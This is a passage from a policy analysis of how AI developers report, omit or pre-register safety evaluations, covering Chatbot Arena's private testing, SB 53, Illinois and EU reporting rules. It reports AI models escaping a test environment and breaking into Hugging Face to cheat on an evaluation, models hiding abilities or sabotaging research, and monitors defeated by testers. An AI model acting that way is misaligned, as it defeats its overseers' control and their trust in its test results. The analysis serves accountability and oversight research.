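| Status | Planned, running, complete or abandoned | Whether the test quietly disappeared |
| Results due | On the day of release, or 1 September if there is no release | When silence becomes suspicious |
| Reason for withholding | Twelve task descriptions withheld as hazardous; all scores published | Whether something other than the result explains a gap |

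The model version matters because developers sometimes test one model and release another. In April 2025 Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, listed Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that the listed model was a customised version, optimised for human preference, and that Meta should have made that clearer. The site then added the publicly released version. It now requires developers who give users early access to a model to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they intend to release.

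Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model, such as writing better prompts, giving it tools or letting it retry. It is probably the easiest part of an evaluation to adjust without anyone noticing. A developer that hopes for a low score on a dangerous skill can stop after one simple prompt, while a critic can keep going for weeks until something works. Either result may be accurate for the effort involved, but readers need to know what the testers did and whether they had planned it.

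The decision field resembles a requirement in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons. At minimum, a developer must say which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it committed to that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Committing with a third party would suit a registry that keeps some fields confidential.

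A registration can be hard to interpret without the study's start date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, notes that its registration is older than its preprint. But a preprint comes out after the results are in, so this doesn't show that the registration came before the results.

People abandon tests for good reasons, such as a bug in the scoring or a newer version of the model, but they may also stop because the early results look bad. An entry marked "abandoned" should therefore give the date, the reason and any results obtained by then. Sponsors of medical trials have a year after the last measurement to report results. That is too long for a model that its developer may replace within months, so it makes more sense to tie the registry's deadline to the model's release, with a fallback date for models that never come out.

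### Ten thousand scores or fifty entries

AI evaluations are harder to count than drug trials because developers test their models throughout training. A developer that ran 50 benchmarks on each of 200 saved versions would have 10,000 scores before release. If each score had its own entry, hardly anyone could find the important ones, but a single entry for "safety testing" would let the developer leave out whatever it liked.

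Reuel and colleagues' work on Evaluation Cards offers a way to specify what a published score measures. It sorts every score into five levels, from top to bottom: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that combines several benchmarks, the individual benchmark, a subset of its questions, and the measure. In their example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced questions of one benchmark, MATH-500, as listed by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

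A registry should probably have one entry per benchmark. If a developer registered only a family of benchmarks, it could run several and report the one with the most favorable result. Separate entries for every subset and measure would add paperwork but little information, because one entry can list them all. One entry can also cover repeated runs, as long as it records how many there were and which model version's score counts. The 10,000 scores would then become 50 entries, each specifying, for example, that the final version's score counts.

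Another way to limit the burden is to register only evaluations meant to support a public claim or a release decision. This would exempt engineers' routine checks on whether training is on track. But a developer could call every test routine and, once the results are in, present the good ones as evidence of safety. To prevent this, the registry would need a rule that a developer can cite a test as evidence of safety only if it registered the test before running it.

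Even under this rule, a developer can keep failures out of the registry. Suppose a model really fails eight of the twenty test suites in the earlier example. The developer could try all twenty privately, register only the twelve that the model passed, and run those again. The second run would remove any passes that were due to luck, but the eight failures would never be recorded. To prevent this, someone must decide which risks need a registered test before every release. A regulator could draw up the list, or the developer could commit to one in its published safety policy before training ends.

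The registration rule should be looser for alarming results. People often discover dangerous behaviour by accident while using a model for something else, and they should be able to report it without having filed an entry first. They could publish the finding with the label "unregistered", then run a registered follow-up to measure how often the behaviour occurs.

### Twenty-seven private versions of Llama 4

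Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is an example of a host that let developers test models in private. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. Developers could also enter unreleased models under false names, see the scores and decide which version to release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025 and traced the disguised models to their developers. It found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. These are minimum figures, because the data came from a sample of contests rather than the host's logs. Meta also had 16 versions on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Researchers could find the tests only because the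 public was voting on them, so they could not have found tests run on a developer's own computers.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the models are all the same. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering one model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer that can pick the higher score still benefits from that error.

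The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 10 points. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average, which is between the two sides' estimates. The bias shrinks as new votes come in after the release, and LMArena says it eventually disappears.

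Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They suspected only some developers knew about private testing, because they saw no private models from academic labs. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, so the earlier policy may not have made this clear.

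Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score would have created a small registry. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test multiple versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is finished. The site now marks the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records dozens of public additions between April and October 2026 but no private versions.

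Arena treats released models differently. Once it starts testing a released model, nobody can stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. This rule is close to what a registry would require, and it suggests that the obstacle to extending it is commercial rather than technical.

New votes deal well with the inflated score, but readers still cannot see how many versions a developer tried. That number matters more for safety than for a popularity ranking. A developer can reasonably test 27 versions and release the safest, but if the other 26 failed, the good result may depend on small details of training that the next update could undo. This may soon become a practical issue for Arena, which in October 2026 launched an Alignment Index that ranks AI agents on problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

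Arena would be an awkward choice to run a registry, because the developers on its leaderboard are presumably among the customers of its paid evaluation service. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### Databases of results, incidents and models

Several existing databases could supply part of a registry. The Evaluation Cards database holds about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks from 30 organisations. Much of this comes from Every Eval Ever, a shared collection that accepts results from anyone in a common format. Comparing results in the database can reveal inconsistencies. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5%. But such comparisons are rarely possible, because 98.2%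 of model-benchmark pairs had only one source.

Evaluation Cards include a field for a link to a pre-registration, but it is empty for every benchmark. More importantly, the database is built from what people have published, so if a developer runs a test and doesn't report it, the database looks the same as if the test had never happened. It could still supply the published results for a registry, which would match them to entries that developers had filed beforehand.

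*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects reported failures of AI agents and separates harm that occurred from harm that researchers only demonstrated. It has a similar gap, because public reports of failures don't record how often people used the agents without trouble. The paper therefore warns against using the registry to calculate failure rates or rank companies.

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a database closer to a true registry, though for research experiments and not for developers' release tests. The database would spare researchers from repeating one another's failures. Scher also thought that automated researchers might one day read thousands of negative results, more than any human would have time to read, and use them to predict how AI systems will behave.

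Scher nevertheless concluded that the database was probably not a good idea. Private work would stay outside it, and researchers would have to spend time writing up failures for a venue their colleagues might not respect. A failed experiment is also weak evidence unless the people who ran it were competent, so someone qualified would have to review the entries, perhaps instead of doing better work. Scher preferred cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

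These objections are stronger against a library of research findings than against a list of tests. An entry with nine short fields takes minutes to write, and it is useful even if the test was poor, because it mainly serves to show that the test took place. The objection about private work is harder to answer. A voluntary registry would attract the researchers and developers with the least to hide, and readers would still have to guess about everyone else.

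*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes compulsory national registries to solve that problem. Developers would register each highly capable model with the government before releasing it, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. An entry would cover the model's size, training data, computing power and security, along with the methods and results of any evaluations the developer had conducted. To save effort, a developer could group related models into a family and keep full information only on the most capable ones.

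They surveyed existing registries and found nothing so detailed. New York City lists the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and China requires some providers to file a self-assessment within ten days of publishing an algorithm. A 2023 US executive order required developers of the largest models to report red-team test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's registration duties mostly cover AI used in sensitive areas, such as policing and education.

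McKernon and colleagues propose a registry that would record the results of "any" evaluation, but developers could still omit results they disliked. They would file after testing and before release, when they already knew the results, and the government would have no earlier list of planned tests to compare with the entry. Grouping models into families could also hide a worrying result from a less capable version. Because the registry would be largely confidential, outside readers still could not tell an untested model from one that did badly.

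Its strength is enforcement. Developers who failed to register would face fines set as a percentage of their turnover, and business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. The second measure resembles the journal editors' rule that made researchers register clinical trials, because it withholds something developers want. A government that set up such a registry could also record a start date, a status and a due date for each evaluation. It could publish these with the names of the model and the test, and keep the rest confidential.

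## What test results do SB 53 and other US state laws make developers disclose?

No government seems to run a compulsory registry of AI evaluations, but three US states have passed laws that make developers disclose some of their safety results. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois closely resemble it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk tests and the results when they release a new frontier model. They do not have to list every test they ran or publish any results for models they never release.

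### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets developers' duties using two thresholds, for computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with a trillion parameters would pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

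Under SB 53, only large developers must publish anything about their test results. A smaller company that releases a frontier model must publish basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but the law's civil penalties do not apply to it. Academics, outside evaluators and campaigners have no reporting duties, so the law does not stop them from publishing only their most alarming results.

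The law also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore does not require developers to disclose tests of bias or of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

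### Two public documents and two confidential ones

Large developers have to produce four kinds of document that might reveal something about their testing.

| Document | What it contains | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its approach to testing, safeguards and outside assessors | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | The public |
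| Transparency report | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By the time of release | The public |
| Internal-use summary | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State officials |
| Critical safety incident report | The date, a short description and why the incident qualifies | Within 15 days of discovery | State officials; anonymised totals go to the Legislature from 2027 |

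The framework partly resembles a pre-registered plan. A developer says in advance which capabilities would worry it and how it will look for them, and it breaks the law if it doesn't do what it said. But the developer chooses the thresholds and can change them at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As written, the law seems to let a developer see a worrying result, raise the threshold, release the model and publish the change a few weeks later.

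The transparency report can be part of a system card, so developers that already publish one need little extra paperwork. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This requirement resembles the "reason for withholding" field in a registry entry. However, it covers only material that was in the document and then removed, so a developer doesn't have to explain why it left out a test it never mentioned.

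SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could break the ban by playing down a danger or by exaggerating one, for example by overstating its model's hacking ability to impress investors.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a violation to the Attorney General. These employees may be the most likely source of information about an omitted test, since few others would know about it.

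### What a summary can leave out

Suppose the model in the earlier example, which fails eight of twenty test suites, belongs to a large developer in California. The developer must summarise the assessments it conducted "pursuant to" its framework, but it writes the framework itself. If the framework names all twenty suites, leaving out the eight failures would break the law. If it promises only "appropriate testing for hacking ability", the developer can say that the twelve suites the model passed were the assessment and the other eight were exploratory.

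The law does not define "assessment", which could mean a single test or the whole exercise, and it does not specify how detailed a summary must be. A paragraph giving the developer's conclusion without scores might be enough. The developer does not have to disclose how many tests it started, when it ran them, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities or which tests it abandoned.

The ban on misleading statements may close part of this gap. A developer whose model failed eight tests could hardly write that its testing "found no sign" of dangerous hacking ability without violating the ban. But it could truthfully write that "the model passed the twelve tests described below", and a court would have to decide whether leaving out the eight failures made that statement misleading. The Attorney General would also have to learn of the failures first.

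Some developers publish much more than the law requires. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February with a model for writing software, describes three tests of hacking ability and the limitations of each. It discloses that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one test because of technical problems. It also reports that hired testers found six methods that consistently defeated a monitoring system meant to block dangerous requests, and that UK AISI found another in about ten hours.

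The card also shows how much choice developers still have over which results to report. It includes only "a subset" of one group of content tests. For hacking competitions, OpenAI used to report results at high-school, college and professional level but now reports only the professional level, because the models have improved. These omissions seem harmless, but readers can assess them only because OpenAI disclosed them.

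### OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project

GPT-5.3-Codex also led to the first prominent accusation of violating SB 53. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its framework, because it passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

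OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it said it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

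OpenAI's reading is defensible, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to succeed at sabotage. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It therefore based its decision not to require the safeguards on an ability it could not measure well. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

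The dispute resembles one over outcome switching, in which researchers see a result and then explain what their plan had meant. OpenAI did at least publish its interpretation with the model, and critics could challenge it because the framework and the test results were public. But if ambiguity is a good defence, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

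The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no public ruling or penalty seems to have followed.

### An intrusion below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, saying the company had failed to check that the environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

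This incident was probably the most alarming result of an AI safety test that year, but California said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if the risk meets the law's high bar for casualties or damage.

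The closest match is a clause about models that use deception to get around their developer's controls. It applies only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. The OpenAI models got around controls, and the test does not seem to have been designed to see whether they would. But it is debatable whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer.

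The public learned about the intrusion because OpenAI disclosed it. SB 53's other documents might not have revealed it either. A summary of risks from internal use could have covered the intrusion if testing a model counts as using it, but OpenAI would have sent that summary to state officials in confidence.

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be needed but could also create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals. The proposal could reveal more incidents, but as reported, it did not ask for developers to publish more of their ordinary test results, where selective reporting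 is hardest to detect.

California has also used powers that do not depend on a developer's own reports. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. It sued the company in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office alleged that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The office also called the company a public nuisance in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal idea than SB 53 and does not depend on that law's definition of an incident. The state can also subpoena records that a developer would never have to publish, though usually only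 after something has gone wrong.

### A model that OpenAI never released

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

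OpenAI probably did not have to publish a report on those tests. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the California Legislature defines as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate or help develop it does not count. OpenAI could therefore have sent Astra to several outside evaluators without publishing anything, as long as it did not also give the model to customers for ordinary use.

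OpenAI still had to explain in its framework how it assessed risks from using its models internally, and it had to follow that framework. If it assessed the catastrophic risk from using Astra inside the company, it had to send the state a confidential summary. Even then, some alignment tests might not have counted as assessments of catastrophic risk, because a model can often mislead users about its work without creating a risk of mass casualties or of escaping control.

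If disclosure depends on release, the public record will mostly describe models that developers judged safe enough to sell. Medicine may have a similar gap for drugs that companies abandon. Test results on an unreleased model still matter, though less than those on a model the public can use, because the developer may use it internally and its next model may share the same training methods and faults. When OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, SB 53 required a report on the assessments of that model, but not on how its predecessor had failed.

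OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public knew there had been bad results. But under SB 53, a developer could shelve a model without saying anything.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act than the one enacted in late 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the earlier version for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. That ban would have given the state a reason to examine test results before a release. The enacted law follows California's approach. It requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents to state officials, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes it as harmonising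 directly with existing rules. New York therefore seems unlikely to make developers disclose many test results that California does not.

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and most duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

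The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit. Large developers will have to pay an independent third party to check that they comply with the law, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor with access to a developer's records could compare the published summary with the tests behind it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a framework start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

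California nearly adopted the same rule. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In September 2026 the state passed separate laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

### Could federal law replace the state laws?

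Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws, but as of early December 2026 it had not done so for frontier AI, and SB 53 remained in force. The White House has tried to limit state regulation by other means. The three state laws may face a challenge under Executive Order 14365, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the federal government can ask a court to strike one down, and agencies can sometimes override state rules if Congress has given them that power.

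A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to LawAI, a legal research group, the draft also contains transparency and incident-reporting duties like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a system of independent auditors supervised by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers might face closer checks than they do in California now if Congress passed both the pre-emption and these requirements. If it passed only the pre-emption, the public would lose the only US laws that require developers to disclose these results.

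OpenAI published its own blueprint in the same week, proposing to write the states' approach into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

None of this has passed. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Later that month, the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls and independent auditors, but Lau and colleagues describe it as voluntary. The Congress elected in November seems more supportive of regulation, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill could face a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

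SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. It has no such option for transparency reports, so developers would still have to publish their summaries unless Congress pre-empted that part of the law.

### Is the law too weak or too costly?

Some of SB 53's supporters see it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and the government checks what they disclose. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make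 sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The contributors know the subject well, but not all are disinterested. One has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the state agency that receives reports under SB 53.

SB 53 currently requires the state to review the incident reports that developers file, but it doesn't require any official to compare a transparency report with the underlying tests. Europe's experience with drug regulation suggests that this matters, since sponsors there uploaded documents that lacked basic results and nobody seems to have checked them.

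The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, takes a similar view to Carnegie's on the basic approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good reason not to write particular benchmarks into law, which developers would soon outgrow, but a weaker reason to let developers omit how many tests they ran, since that number is meaningful whatever the tests are.

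Other critics want much more than disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard, requires no outside verification and lets companies rewrite their frameworks. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has said that Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch".

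Critics of the cost mostly object to rules that differ between states. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal law. Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier AI laws are a patchwork. Levi and colleagues say that Illinois adds to one, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard. For test results, Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems closer to the truth, because a developer could probably use much of the same system card in all three states, although the Illinois audits will be a real extra cost.

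People also disagree about whether the law covers the right models and companies. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) points out that if the definition of a frontier model is too broad, fairly harmless models face unnecessary rules. In the debate over SB 1047, critics also argued that a fixed computing threshold could miss smaller models that become dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but the Legislature would have to adopt them. Howell (2026), another AEI writer, argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that the focus on frontier developers is too narrow and that managing risk in the industries that use AI is just as important.

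The cost objection is much weaker against a modest change to the transparency report. California could require developers to list every catastrophic-risk test they began on a released model and briefly state what happened to each. Developers should already have most of this information, and they could still redact hazardous details. Extending the list to shelved models would be more controversial, because developers would have to disclose results for products that nobody outside the company can use.

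## What test results must developers give to European authorities and the public?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to show a regulator much more of their testing than they have to publish. Most large developers have agreed to send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each new model, with the results of every relevant evaluation and some randomly selected transcripts. The public gets at most a summary. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel developers to answer its questions and to fine them, but the questions it is known to have asked have been about security and incidents, not missing tests.

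### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that could spread widely and cause harm, for example to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Article 55 does not require them to publish any results, and officials must treat what they receive as confidential.

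The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document from July 2025, specifies what developers should hand over. Developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, though signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Those who don't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

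The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer outside the Code must still show the Commission that it meets Article 55, but not necessarily through a Model Report. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

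### What goes into a Model Report

A signatory to the Code must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. Six of the Code's measures set out the report's contents.

| Measure | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | A description of the model, its training, its uses, its different versions and how it is meant to behave |
| 7.2 | A detailed argument that the systemic risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and how the developer decided to go ahead |
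| 7.3 | The developer's analysis of the risks, the evaluation results behind it, and the safeguards |
| 7.4 | Available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using any |
| 7.5 | News that changes the wider picture of risk, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow |
| 7.6 | Updates with a log of changes, usually every six months for the most capable models, and sooner if something undermines the safety argument |

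Measure 7.3 does the most to limit selective reporting. The developer must supply "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For each evaluation, it must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and what it did to draw out the model's full abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where that makes sense.

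These details match several fields in the invented registry entry for a hacking test. But the developer writes the report after testing, and the measure does not require the developer to state when each test began, which main outcome it had planned to use or which tests it abandoned.

A separate document, the safety framework, partly fills this gap. Each signatory must use it to set out, in general terms, how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept. The signatory must also name trigger points, such as an amount of training computation, at which it will run lighter tests. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Officials can then check whether the Model Report includes the tests the developer promised in the framework. But two weeks before release is late for a plan,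 since much of the testing may already be over.

### Five random transcripts

With each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, along with any transcripts that are important for understanding a risk. It must supply more random samples if the AI Office asks.

If a model misbehaves in 50 of the 1,000 transcripts from one test, a developer can easily pick out five clean examples, and a critic five alarming ones. Choosing the examples at random prevents this kind of selection. The story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker would probably have misled fewer people if it had come with a few ordinary transcripts from the same test.

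Five random transcripts can easily miss uncommon behaviour, however. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of transcripts, the chance that none of the five contains it is (1 − *p*)⁵. That is 33% for a behaviour that appears in a fifth of transcripts, 77% for one that appears in 5%, and 95% for one that appears in 1%. Officials can learn more by reading samples from several evaluations together. If the same 5% problem runs through twenty evaluations, the chance that all hundred samples miss it is less than 1%. For rarer problems, the AI Office would have to use its right to ask for more, since ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 clean samples.

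The developer also draws the samples itself, and Measure 7.3 does not specify how. For the behaviour that appears a fifth of the time, one randomly drawn set has a 33% chance of not showing it. A developer that drew three sets and sent the one showing it least would have about a 70% chance of sending a set without it. The AI Office could prevent this by having developers number all their transcripts and then choosing the numbers itself.

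### How much the word "relevant" leaves to the developer

Random samples do not help when a developer omits an evaluation entirely. Under SB 53, the developer described earlier could justify omitting the eight test suites its model failed by calling them exploratory. That excuse is weaker in Europe, where a test's relevance depends on what it shows about the risk, not on why the developer ran it. A failed test of hacking ability is plainly relevant to whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities.

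Two other parts of the Code make it harder to omit results. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. In the Code, "the model" also generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer cannot leave out a bad result just because it came from such a version.

A developer could still argue that a result is irrelevant because the test was faulty, a half-trained version is a poor guide to the finished model, or the benchmark adds nothing to two similar ones. Some of these arguments will be right, and the AI Office would not benefit from 10,000 scores from every stage of training. But the developer decides what is relevant after seeing the results, when a flaw in a test may seem more serious if the score was unwelcome. It also does not have to list the tests it judged irrelevant.

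Measure 10.1 gives officials access to more than the report. Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and provide it on request. This covers only evaluations conducted "pursuant to this Chapter", so a determined developer could again claim that the eight failures did not come from such evaluations. A direct question, such as a formal request to list every test of hacking ability that the developer began on the model, would be harder to avoid.

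Models that never reach the market are another gap. OpenAI would not have needed a Model Report for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved. Its report on the later GPT-6.2 Astra would have to compare scores across versions of the model, but it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra counts as one of those versions.

### Who gets to read it

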